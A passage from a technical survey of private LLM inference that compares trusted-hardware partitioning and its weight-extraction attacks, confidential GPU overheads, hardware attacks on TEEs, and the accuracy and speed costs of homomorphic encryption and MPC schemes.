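*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023) tests five designs, each of a different kind. One protects the last layer, one the first four layers, one the 1% of weights with the largest values, and one a random 20% of the layers. The fifth protects the nonlinear layers and disguises the weights outside the trusted hardware. Most companies build such models by fine-tuning a public one, so the attacker copies every exposed weight, fills in the missing ones from the public model, and trains the result on a small number of the protected model's answers.

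The stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone, compared with 4.24 times when there was no protection, so the designs gave very little protection. Zhang and colleagues also looked for better settings, but the amount that had to be inside the protected area varied with the model and the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to splitting the model after fine-tuning, when the private weights can no longer be separated because fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the model. Their alternative, TEESlice, leaves the public model unchanged and trains small private additions that stay inside the protected area. They report that this gives the same protection as keeping the whole model inside, with less than a tenth of the overhead and no loss of accuracy. The company has to build its model this way from the start, on top of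 a public one.

Other designs keep all the large matrices outside the protected area but disguise them. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights, as STIP does, but keeps the permutations in the protected area. That area has to reorder some activations between layers, and a device that saw the same row before and after reordering could work out the permutation. The protected area therefore adds a random mask before reordering and later subtracts the mask's effect from the result.

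Calculating that effect takes a full matrix multiplication, which is the work the design was supposed to move outside the trusted hardware. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, show how an attacker can cancel the masks when a system avoids this work by storing a few masks with their effects and mixing them in new random proportions each time. Suppose the system stores just one mask, (1, 2), and the activations are (5, 4). Adding 3 times the mask to the activations gives (8, 10), and adding 7 times the mask gives (12, 18). In both cases, the second number minus twice the first is −6, the same as for the unmasked activations, because the mask cancels out. With more stored masks the attacker needs longer combinations, but a row has thousands of numbers, which is enough to cancel the few masks the system stores.

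Saini and colleagues used this to recover the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. The attack needs neither a public version of the model nor a flaw in the hardware. They also defeated the integrity checks in two other designs, Soter and TSQP, which mix test inputs with known answers into the real data. These test inputs are also mixtures of a few stored ones, so an attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with the rest of the data. Fresh masks would stop the first attack, but using them would require the protected area to load and multiply the full weight matrices.

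Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, attack the disguises directly. They show that the weight transformations of seven published designs are all special cases of one formula:

W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ

S changes a few scattered weights, L adds a mask with a simple repetitive structure (a low-rank matrix), D multiplies each column by a number, and Π shuffles the columns. The protected area can undo each of these with little computation.

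Scaling and shuffling the columns of W do not hide their directions. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way, and shuffling only changes its position. If the public model has a column (3.1, 3.9), the attacker can match it to (6, 8). The mask L does change directions, but designs that use it renew it regularly while W stays the same. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, uses these renewals, which are meant to protect the weights, by comparing four masked versions to separate L from W. It then fine-tunes the result on at most 1% as much data as the company trained on.

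The Collapse attack extracted accurate copies of models protected by three recent designs, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. ArrowCloak's designers had built it after breaking earlier disguises. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that also mixes columns and rows. On average, it reduced the copies' accuracy to what an attacker could get from the model's answers alone. However, they tested it only against the existing form of Collapse and explicitly don't claim that it is secure in general. Given how ArrowCloak fared, a company should not rely on the new disguise until it has been tested against an attack aimed at it.

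### What confidential GPUs cost

A confidential GPU makes these splits unnecessary, because the whole model fits in its protected memory. Published overheads for language models range from nothing measurable to nearly 40%.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 7B on a rented H100, the first Nvidia GPU with a confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced throughput (tokens per second) by 4.4% to 7.5%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

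Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on an H100 in Google's cloud. Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, measured against the ordinary run as in the other studies. The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential throughput instead. The first token also took 21.8% and 27.8% longer to arrive. On the Qwen model, the confidential GPU reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, and the ordinary one at about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential GPU and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one, so a service sized from a lightly loaded test could fail badly at peak times.

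Asad and Grunseid traced the overhead on the newer B200 to communication. The GPU does arithmetic almost as fast in confidential mode as outside it, but every command the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, generating a token for each of eight simultaneous requests took about 185 commands, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay, and larger batches spread the rest over more requests.

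The largest loss came from a scheduling problem. Normally the processor copies each new token back while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for that copy. With the unpatched serving software SGLang, Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% of its throughput. After patches moved the copy to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model had no measurable loss in one series of tests and lost at most 6.5% in another.

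With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds a minimum overhead that software can't remove. Most of this traffic comes from processing the prompt, so the performance loss is larger when answers are short.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
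| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software as shipped | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 simultaneous requests | Within noise |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
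| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so it is unclear how much of the loss they measured better software would have removed. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, which is a reason for caution about the lowest figures, although they also published the worst ones. The patches were not yet standard in mid-2026, so a company that turned on confidential mode without them could have lost a third of its throughput. None of these figures includes attestation time, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure.

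Small models can run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues, whose work Intel supported, ran Llama 2 7B inside protected areas on Intel processors, which reduced throughput by 5% to 11% on a single chip. For small batches, renting a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as renting the processor, but at a batch size of 128 the two cost the same.

### What operators promise

Operators promise different protections depending on their role. Meta runs AI features on WhatsApp messages through Private Processing, a service that uses confidential virtual machines and GPUs. It promises query privacy, saying that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read the messages. Because Meta owns the model and runs the machines, it has no reason to hide the weights from the host. Microsoft rents out confidential H100 machines and says that they protect customers' models as well as their data. The company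 in the hospital's case needs this protection for its model.

The protection also depends on the generation of GPU. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 does not encrypt its memory and leaves the direct links between GPUs unprotected. The memory is harder to tap than ordinary memory modules because it sits in the same package as the chip. Asad and Grunseid describe the B200 as protecting both the memory and the links, though they measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

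### Attacks on the hardware

Yaluhin, who works at the blockchain company ChainSafe Systems, scored schemes on performance, usefulness and how well their threat model fits real use. No family of schemes met more than two of the three criteria. Schemes based on trusted hardware fell short because every such scheme in the survey ignores the side channels to which it is most exposed. A side channel is anything the host can observe without reading the protected data, such as running time or the pattern of memory accesses.

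The papers in this section fit that finding. Zhou et al. and Zhang et al. exclude side channels from their scope, and Saini et al. assume a perfect protected area. In 2018, Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged the attacks on SGX but expected Intel to eventually make it secure enough.

Language models make some of these channels easy to exploit. The attack in *Whisper Leak* would work on a confidential GPU that streams its answers, unless the service adds padding. Memory access patterns might also show which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. Nvidia restricts precise timers and profiling tools in confidential mode to limit such leaks, but the host can still time the computation from outside.

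In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed a stronger attack, Heracles, on AMD's confidential virtual machines. An attacker who controlled the host's software could, without physical access, move encrypted memory pages and see how their ciphertext changed. This let the attacker test guesses about the contents and recover secrets such as passwords and keys. AMD responded by letting the virtual machine forbid such moves, and newer AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the host.

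Physical attacks have proved harder to defend against. When server processors encrypt memory, the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device they built for under $1,000 and placed between a server's memory module and its circuit board. With the device and administrator rights, they extracted keys from protected areas on current Intel and AMD processors, including the keys that sign attestation statements.

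A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen record, because the cloud provider could take the key from one machine and use it to sign statements for another that has no protection. The hospital would find the signature genuine and send its record to a server that the provider can read. The company would lose its weights in the same way. Nvidia's GPUs don't prevent this, because the hospital relies on the processor's statement to know that the GPU is attached to a protected virtual machine.

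Researchers published two more attacks that month, both on older memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a $50 device that an attacker needs to install only once. The device redirects memory addresses, which let the researchers access data in Intel's protected areas and defeat attestation on AMD's. WireTap, by many of the same researchers as TEE.fail, extracted an attestation key from SGX.

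Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. The hospital and the company therefore have to rely on the provider's guards, cameras and access rules, unless they can verify where the machine is and who can open it.

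## Measuring accuracy loss

A confidential GPU runs the original weights with ordinary arithmetic, so its answers are as good as the unprotected model's. HE and MPC change the arithmetic, which can change the answers. Papers use "accuracy" to mean two different things when they report this effect.

Task accuracy is how often the model is right. Fidelity is how closely the private run matches an unprotected run of the same model on the same inputs. In *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured both for NEXUS, their system for running transformers entirely under CKKS. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, NEXUS reduced BERT-Base's accuracy from 70.04% to 69.88% and Llama 3 8B's from 82.75% to 81.24%. Llama lost about nine times as many points but was still much more accurate than BERT-Base.

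The protected Llama is the better choice for the hospital. For comparing schemes, the accuracy losses are more useful than the protected scores, because the 11-point gap between those scores comes almost entirely from the models, and another scheme could have used either model. Fidelity isolates the effect of the scheme because the weights and questions stay the same and only the computation differs.

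The difference in accuracy between a private run and an unprotected one is only a rough measure of fidelity. Suppose the unprotected model classifies 90 of 100 patient records correctly, and the private run gets four of those wrong but corrects four others. Both runs score 90%, but eight patients get different answers. Comparing the answers record by record would reveal this, but most of the results below are only differences in overall accuracy.

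### Rounding

HE and MPC compute on whole numbers, so schemes multiply fractions by a large scale and round the results. According to Zhang and colleagues, BOLT and BumbleBee, two systems that combine HE with MPC, use 32-bit numbers and a scale of 2¹², or 4,096. The number 0.3 becomes 1,228.8, which the system rounds down to 1,228. Squaring that gives 1,507,984, which has a scale of 2²⁴. To return to the original scale, the parties divide by 4,096 and drop the remainder, a step called truncation. The result is 368, which represents 0.0898 instead of 0.09. Without truncation, the next multiplication would raise the scale to 2³⁶, and the number would no longer fit in 32 bits. A larger scale reduces the error but requires longer numbers and therefore more traffic.

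CKKS has a similar step, and its operations also add noise. Zhang and colleagues put the error from encoding and encrypting a number at no more than 0.00000007, and the error from one bootstrapping at about 0.00004, roughly 600 times as much. Bootstrapping relies on a polynomial approximation, and a simpler polynomial can make it faster but less accurate.

NEXUS's measured average error on GELU was 0.00077. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the encrypted arithmetic adds only about a millionth, so nearly all of the error must come from the polynomials that approximate GELU.

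### Polynomials and their intervals

A polynomial can follow GELU closely over a limited interval. For example,

p(x) = 0.5x + 0.37x² − 0.033x⁴

stays within 0.02 of GELU for every x from −2 to 2. Outside that interval, it soon goes badly wrong.

| x | GELU(x) | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.163 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.952 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 2.157 |
| 4 | 4.000 | −0.528 |
| 6 | 6.000 | −26.448 |

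One such value can corrupt many others. The next layer normalisation divides the row by its standard deviation, so a stray −26 shrinks every other number in the row, and the layers after that spread the error to later tokens.

One remedy is to use different polynomials for different input ranges. NEXUS treats GELU as 0 below −4, as a cubic from −4 to −1.95, as a polynomial of degree 6 from −1.95 to 3, and as x itself above 3. The server can't tell which piece applies to an encrypted input, so it computes all of them and multiplies each by an encrypted 0 or 1. The comparison that produces the 0 or 1 is also a polynomial, so its inputs must fall within a limited range too. NEXUS assumes inputs between −8 and 8, and all the inputs in its experiments fell inside that range.

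The alternative is a single polynomial over an interval wide enough for every input. The designers of Themis, the open-source system mentioned earlier that runs Llama 3 8B on encrypted prompts, give a standard bound for the degree d that is enough:

d ≥ h (C/τ)^(1/s)

Here h is half the length of the interval, τ is the largest error allowed, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, doubling the interval's length doubles the degree, and allowing more error lowers it. In Themis, raising the permitted error for SiLU, the GELU-like activation in Llama, from 0.00024 to 0.0038 reduced the average degree per layer from 64 to 31.

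A few extreme inputs can therefore make a high-degree polynomial necessary for every input. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) found inputs as large as 2,244 to RMSNorm, Llama's version of layer normalisation. The largest arise when the model first processes certain special tokens. Park and colleagues put such tokens before every prompt and compute their effect in advance. This computation can be unencrypted because the tokens contain no user data. The method cut the largest RMSNorm input to 7.65 and the largest SiLU input from 23.00 to 10.82.

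They also rotate the activations, which spreads a large number over many positions. For instance, rotating (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives (5.7, 5.7). They adjust the neighbouring weights to cancel the rotation, so the model still computes the same function. Themis uses the same rotations, and neither system needs retraining.

The intervals still come from observed data. Themis records the largest and smallest inputs on sample text and widens the range by a factor of 1.2. It reports that large inputs were typically about the same size in Wikipedia articles and general web text, although some layers differed. It also notes that this does not guarantee that every input will stay inside its interval. The hospital's records, which contain many drug codes and laboratory values, may resemble neither sample.

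Bootstrapping tolerates unexpected inputs better than the polynomials do. Park and colleagues calculate that a value twice as large as expected loses only two more bits of precision during bootstrapping, so they use the observed ranges for bootstrapping and more cautious ranges for the polynomials.

If a value leaves its interval and garbles the answer, the hospital may not be able to resend the query safely, because AR-HE's security assumptions rule out resending it.

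Some schemes avoid part of the problem by computing nonlinear layers another way. Hybrid schemes use HE for linear layers and MPC for nonlinear ones, and *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) cites MPC's high accuracy on nonlinear layers as the advantage of this split. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines CKKS with TFHE, another form of HE, to generate text. TFHE can look up the values of any function in a table, but Zeng and colleagues note that it stores only one number per ciphertext, which makes it much less efficient.

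### Close approximations on classification tests

Close approximations usually reduce accuracy only slightly on standard tests. The table shows NEXUS's results on three tests from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain either model.

| Model | Test | Unprotected | NEXUS | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | RTE | 70.04% | 69.88% | 0.16 |
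| BERT-Base | SST-2 | 92.36% | 92.11% | 0.25 |
| BERT-Base | QNLI | 90.30% | 89.90% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | RTE | 82.75% | 81.24% | 1.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | SST-2 | 94.94% | 94.46% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | QNLI | 90.70% | 90.20% | 0.50 |

Huang and colleagues quote an accuracy loss of 0.20% to 0.40% for BERT-Base, while the original results give 0.16 to 0.40 points. Llama lost more accuracy than BERT on every test, as expected if more error builds up over Llama's 32 layers than over BERT's 12.

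The public validation set for RTE has 277 questions, so each answer changes accuracy by 0.36 percentage points. If Zhang and colleagues used that set, BERT's loss on RTE is less than one answer and Llama's is about four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

*Nimbus*, which splits activations between the user and the owner, approximates GELU and softmax with simpler polynomials fitted to the input distribution, so they are most accurate on common inputs. Its average accuracy loss was 0.08% compared with unprotected inference. The polynomials have larger errors on rare inputs, but these have little effect on an average over a standard test.

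### The maximum before softmax

The exponentials in softmax grow quickly with the score. For example, e²⁰ is about 485 million. Ordinary software therefore first subtracts the row's largest score from every score in the row, so no exponent is above zero. This does not change the result because it divides every exponential by the same number.

Finding the largest score requires comparisons. These are practical in MPC schemes, but Huang and colleagues explain that under HE they need too many bootstrapping operations to be practical. NEXUS subtracts a constant instead of the largest score.

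With exact arithmetic, the server could subtract any constant. Scores of 2 and 0 give the proportions 0.881 and 0.119 whether it subtracts 2 or 12 from both. With rounding, though, subtracting 12 can fail. It leaves exponents of −10 and −12, and e⁻¹⁰ is about 0.00005. At a scale of 4,096, the smallest number above zero is 0.00024, so both exponentials round to 0 and the scheme has to divide zero by zero. CKKS usually keeps more digits, so the constant can be further off before this happens.

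A constant that is too small causes the opposite problem, because it leaves positive exponents. NEXUS approximates eˣ as (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶ only for x ≤ 0. At x = −1 this gives 0.3672, close to the true 0.3679. At x = 20 it gives 231 million, less than half the true value.

The designers of Themis choose a constant for each layer from sample data, and a separate one for each attention head where the scores vary most. They then divide the scores by a power of two, so that the exponential needs to be accurate only over a short interval, and undo the division with the identity

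softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

For example, the softmax of (1, 0) is (0.731, 0.269). The squares are 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing them by their sum gives (0.881, 0.119), the softmax of (2, 0). Each squaring doubles any relative error in the ratio between two proportions, so the first exponential has to be more accurate than the final result.

### Simpler layers and retraining

A designer can replace a function with a simpler one instead of approximating it closely. MPCFormer replaces both softmax and GELU with quadratic functions. For softmax, it uses a square such as (x + 5)² in place of eˣ and then divides by the sum as usual. For the scores 2, 0 and −8, softmax gives the third token a weight of 0.00004, so the model practically ignores it. The squares are 49, 25 and 9, which give that token a weight of 0.11. A token with a score of −15 would get a square of 100 and outweigh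 all the others.

The company can retrain the model to work with the new functions, but this takes training data and computing time and produces a different model. Luo and colleagues measured how much accuracy retraining recovers. They compared CENTAUR with PUMA, which keeps the original functions; MPCFormer; and SecFormer, which replaces softmax but approximates GELU more closely. The BERT columns show the average of five GLUE scores (higher is better), and the GPT-2 columns show perplexity averaged over two sets of Wikipedia text (lower is better).

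| System | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | GPT-2 Base | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 79.7 | 82.1 | 22.3 | 15.2 |
| PUMA | 79.7 | 82.1 | 22.3 | 15.2 |
| CENTAUR | 79.7 | 82.1 | 22.3 | 15.2 |
| SecFormer, not retrained | 75.9 | 79.6 | 103.2 | 117.5 |
| SecFormer, retrained | 78.8 | 80.8 | 103.1 | 119.1 |
| MPCFormer, not retrained | 48.0 | 36.7 | 470.5 | 245.3 |
| MPCFormer, retrained | 75.4 | 56.1 | 477.1 | 248.5 |

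Without retraining, MPCFormer's BERT models seem to ignore their input. On three of the five tests, both sizes of BERT got the same scores (0.0, 81.2 and 52.7), which are what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. An average of 48.0 therefore makes the model look better than it was.

Retraining restored most of BERT-Base's accuracy. It helped BERT-Large much less under MPCFormer, where the model still scored 0.0 on CoLA, a test of grammar. It did not help GPT-2, which had a perplexity of 477, compared with 22 for the original model. A perplexity of 477 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 477 candidates. The designers of a competing system ran these tests, and the retrained scores depend on how well they did the retraining. The scores without retraining do not depend on that, and GPT-2's are just as bad.

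Retraining also makes it easy to measure fidelity against the wrong model. If a company compares private and unprotected runs of the same retrained SecFormer model, the loss may be close to zero, but the retrained model scores 0.9 points below the BERT-Base it started from. The baseline should be the model the company would have used without the scheme.

Replacement is also used outside transformers. Huang and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in their image classifiers, following earlier work on HE. Max pooling keeps the largest number in a small group, so (1, 9, 2, 0) becomes 9. Average pooling takes the mean, which is 3.

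*PowerSoftmax* describes a choice between large polynomials, which make HE less efficient, and replacements made before training, which may not scale to larger models. It proposes a variant of attention that trains stably and is easy to approximate. A company that trains its own models could adopt this variant from the start, but it doesn't help a company that wants to protect an existing model.

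### Model-preserving schemes

*Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 CKKS frameworks that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the paper, an implementation is model-preserving if it runs a standard model without retraining it or replacing its layers, and keeps the whole prompt encrypted. Only 20% of the implementations qualified, which would be four. Most reported results for encrypted language models therefore involve an altered model or a partly exposed prompt.

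The definition combines fidelity with query privacy, so failing it doesn't by itself imply a loss of accuracy. Park and colleagues, for example, process up to 4,096 tokens but encrypt only the last 128, so their system would fail at that length however accurate it was.

Al Badawi and colleagues also report that model-preserving approximations keep task accuracy high from BERT-Tiny up to Llama 3 8B. Their framework, POLARIS, runs encrypted inference only for BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini, so the result for larger models can't come from encrypted runs of POLARIS. All four authors work at Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that HE can run unmodified models. This is less of a concern for the 20% figure, which reflects badly on most of the field, though it does favour POLARIS because POLARIS is model-preserving.

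### From classification to long answers

Classification is a lenient test of how closely private inference matches the original model. If a model scores "yes" at 2.1 and "no" at −1.3, an error of 0.1 in either score does not change the answer. A language model writing an answer chooses each token from as many as 128,000, and the best two are often almost tied, so a small error can change the choice. The private run then continues from a different text.

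Small rates of disagreement therefore add up. If the private run picks a different token 0.4% of the time, the chance that a 500-token answer comes out identical is 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 13%. Many of the altered answers would be just as good, so fidelity could be low while task accuracy stayed the same. For a diagnosis, the hospital would want to know whether the answers had become less accurate or only different.

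Selecting the next token under encryption also adds error. An older method adds some error for each candidate it compares. Zhang and colleagues measured its average error as 0.019 with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. NEXUS finds the maximum in about 15 rounds, like a knockout tournament, and its error was 0.00076.

Most accuracy figures for encrypted Llama models still come from classification tasks. *MOAI* (2026), which runs transformers entirely under HE, finds a negligible difference between Llama 3 8B's GLUE scores on plaintext and encrypted inputs. Although Llama 3 8B can generate text, GLUE only requires it to produce a label.

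Park and colleagues measured perplexity, which is more relevant to writing. They ran Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B unencrypted at several levels of precision, with rounding and added noise to imitate CKKS.

| Size of the simulated errors | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁹ (0.002) | 5.51 | 6.33 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (0.001) | 5.49 | 6.15 |
| 2⁻¹¹ (0.0005) | 5.49 | 6.14 |
| 2⁻¹² (0.0002) | 5.49 | 6.13 |
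| Unprotected | 5.49 | 6.13 |

They chose 2⁻¹² for their encrypted system and report its running times but not its perplexity. The simulation shows that CKKS noise alone does not necessarily harm the model. It provides little evidence about inputs that fall outside a polynomial's interval.

Themis reports a similar test on Llama 3 8B, but with random errors added only to the results of the nonlinear functions. Errors of up to 0.00226 left perplexity practically unchanged, and errors of up to 0.00284 raised it by 0.047. Llama 3 thus tolerated errors in these results that raised its perplexity by 0.2 when Park and colleagues' simulation added them throughout the computation. Themis warns that random errors only approximate those of a real polynomial, which makes the same error every time it gets the same input. Random errors tend to average out over many numbers, while a polynomial that is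 always slightly too high near zero shifts all numbers in that range in the same direction.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how errors accumulate in generated text. The test gives the model the correct text up to each position and scores its prediction of the next token, so a bad prediction never becomes part of the model's later input. A direct test would generate long answers to the same prompts with the private and unprotected models, compare the answers token by token, and grade both sets for quality.

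Such a test is hard to run under HE. Park and colleagues' system takes 33 seconds per output token, so a 500-token answer would take more than four and a half hours. Simulating the rounding, the noise and the actual polynomials on unencrypted data would be far quicker. The result would also need to be compared with the difference between two unprotected runs, because an unprotected model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, which can make its outputs diverge in the same way.

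## Measuring speed and cost

Three quantities account for nearly all the time a private answer takes:

time = computation + rounds × round-trip time + bytes ÷ bandwidth

A round is an exchange of messages that the parties must finish before they can continue. The round-trip time is how long a message and its reply take to cross the network, and the bandwidth is how much data the connection carries per second. Suppose a protocol needs 2 seconds of computation, 1,000 rounds and 1 GB of traffic. On a local network (LAN) with a round trip of 0.02 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 1 GB per second, it takes 2 + 0.02 + 1 seconds, or about 3 seconds. On a wide-area network (WAN) between distant cities, with a round trip of 70 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 70 MB per second, it takes 2 + 70 + 14 seconds, or about 86 seconds.

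The formula assumes that the parties do one thing at a time. Real systems may be somewhat faster because they can send in both directions at once or compute while they wait. For comparison, *EncFormer* reports that an unprotected run of BERT-Base takes about 4.5 milliseconds on one A100 GPU.

### Where each kind of scheme spends its time

Most MPC systems spend their time on rounds of communication, mainly in the nonlinear layers. To compare numbers in the conversion-based approach, the servers first turn their shares of a number into shares of its individual bits. Take the hospital's 5, which server A holds as 11 (1011 in binary) and server B as 10 (1010), modulo 16. Because 8 to 15 stand for negative numbers, the sign is the top bit of the sum, which depends on whether the lower three bits carry a 1 into it. Here 011 + 010 = 101, with no carry, so the top bit is 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2 and the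 number is positive. To work out a carry, the servers multiply secret bits, which requires them to exchange messages, and each carry depends on the ones before it. For 64-bit numbers, standard circuits need about six exchanges in a row.

The number of rounds depends on the length of these chains, not on how many numbers go through them. For a 128-token input, BERT-Base applies GELU to 128 × 3,072 = 393,216 numbers in each layer. The servers can put all of them in the same messages, but each number adds traffic.

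FSS replaces the chain with a single exchange but requires large single-use keys. A 64-bit comparison needs about 1 kilobyte of key, so one comparison for every GELU input in BERT-Base's 12 layers would need nearly 5 GB of keys. A real system also makes many other comparisons.

HE needs only one round of communication, and its running time goes mainly to computation, especially bootstrapping. In NEXUS, a fresh ciphertext allows 21 successive multiplications before the server has to bootstrap it to reset its noise. According to Zhang and colleagues, softmax and layer normalisation each use 16 of these, GELU uses 14 and a matrix multiplication uses one. The server therefore has to bootstrap four times in every layer, which takes 62.3% of the running time on a CPU.

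Zhang and colleagues reduce this work by choosing where to bootstrap. The inputs to GELU fill 12 ciphertexts, but the output of the matrix multiplication after it fills only 3, so bootstrapping after that multiplication takes a quarter of the work of bootstrapping before it.

### One benchmark on five networks

Huang and colleagues compared the three approaches on the same hardware, with one A6000 GPU per party. For BERT-Base, they used an optimised version of CrypTen for conversion-based MPC, SIGMA for FSS and NEXUS for HE. The table shows the time for one 128-token query, with the online phase alone in brackets.

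| Network | Round trip | Bandwidth | Conversion-based MPC | FSS | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast LAN | 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 5.3 s (5.2 s) | 5.9 s (1.3 s) | 149 s* |
| LAN | 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 9.1 s (8.2 s) | 24 s (2.3 s) | 149 s* |
| Fast WAN | 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 183 s (182 s) | 38 s (33 s) | 149 s* |
| Medium WAN | 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 187 s (186 s) | 55 s (34 s) | 149 s* |
| Slow WAN | 70 ms | 70 MB/s | 243 s (232 s) | 301 s (47 s) | 149 s* |

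The asterisk marks an estimate. BERT-Base's largest layer did not fit in the GPU's memory under HE, so Huang and colleagues timed a smaller layer and scaled the result up. The MPC times are also partly calculated. Huang and colleagues ran both parties on one machine and calculated the communication time from the number of rounds and the message sizes.

On the ordinary LAN, conversion-based MPC is fastest and HE is by far the slowest. On the slow WAN, HE is fastest and FSS is slowest, unless the keys are already in place, when FSS takes only 47 seconds. A paper that reported only online times on a LAN would list FSS at 2.3 seconds, although the same job takes five minutes on the slow WAN with preparation included.

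Huang and colleagues treat the WAN as the realistic case, because non-collusion is hard to guarantee if one provider runs both servers in the same building. A hospital that splits its record between two rival cloud companies probably has to accept some distance between the servers.

### Working backwards from the times

The formula can also be solved for rounds or traffic when a paper doesn't report them. Conversion-based MPC takes 5.2 seconds online on the fast LAN and 182 seconds on the fast WAN. Both networks have the same bandwidth, so the extra 177 seconds come entirely from round trips that are 70 milliseconds longer. Dividing 177 seconds by 70 milliseconds gives about 2,500 rounds, or about 210 for each of the model's 12 layers.

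Comparing the protocol's run times on the two LANs gives its traffic. Both LANs have the same round-trip time, but the protocol takes 3 seconds longer on the slower one. Sending a gigabyte takes 1 second on the slow LAN and 0.02 seconds on the fast one, so the protocol sends about 3 GB. That leaves about 5 seconds for computation.

The predicted time on the slow WAN from these three numbers is 5 + 177 + 44 = 226 seconds, close to the 232 in the table. This agreement is weak evidence that the prediction would hold on real networks, because Huang and colleagues calculated the communication times in much the same way. The other entries below come from the same steps, except HE's traffic, which Zhang and colleagues report.

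| Scheme | Online computation | Rounds | Online traffic | Offline traffic per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion-based MPC | 5 s | 2,500 | 3 GB | 0.8 GB |
| FSS | 1.3 s | 450 | 1 GB | 17 GB |
| HE | 149 s* | 1 | 0.16 GB | None |

*FuseFSS* independently supports the FSS figures, reporting 1.06 GB of online traffic and 18.1 GB of keys for SIGMA on the same model and input length.

The hospital can use these numbers to estimate times for its own network. Suppose its two providers have data centres in the same region, with a round trip of 4 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 400 MB per second. Conversion-based MPC would take about 25 seconds including preparation. FSS would take about 6 seconds if the keys were ready and 53 seconds if they were not. HE would still take 149 seconds.

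### Checking a reported time

To show that MPC is slow, Luo and colleagues report that CrypTen takes 881 seconds to run BERT-Base on a network with a bandwidth of 200 megabits per second and a delay of 40 milliseconds. They attribute 865 of those seconds to sending 66 GB. But 200 megabits per second is 25 MB per second, so sending 66 GB should take 2,640 seconds, about three times as long.

Simultaneous traffic in both directions can explain part of such a gap. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, an earlier system called Iron exchanges 93.3 GB to compute GELU and takes 4,118 seconds at 100 megabits per second. Sending that much in one direction would take 7,464 seconds. If each party sends half and both send at once, the transfer takes 3,732 seconds, which leaves a plausible 386 seconds for computation and communication rounds.

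The same allowance reduces CrypTen's 2,640 seconds to 1,320, which is still far more than 865. Sending 66 GB in 865 seconds would require a connection of about 610 megabits per second. At least one of the figures must be wrong or counted in some unstated way. This affects Luo and colleagues' motivating example but not their measured speedups for CENTAUR, which come from tests on other networks.

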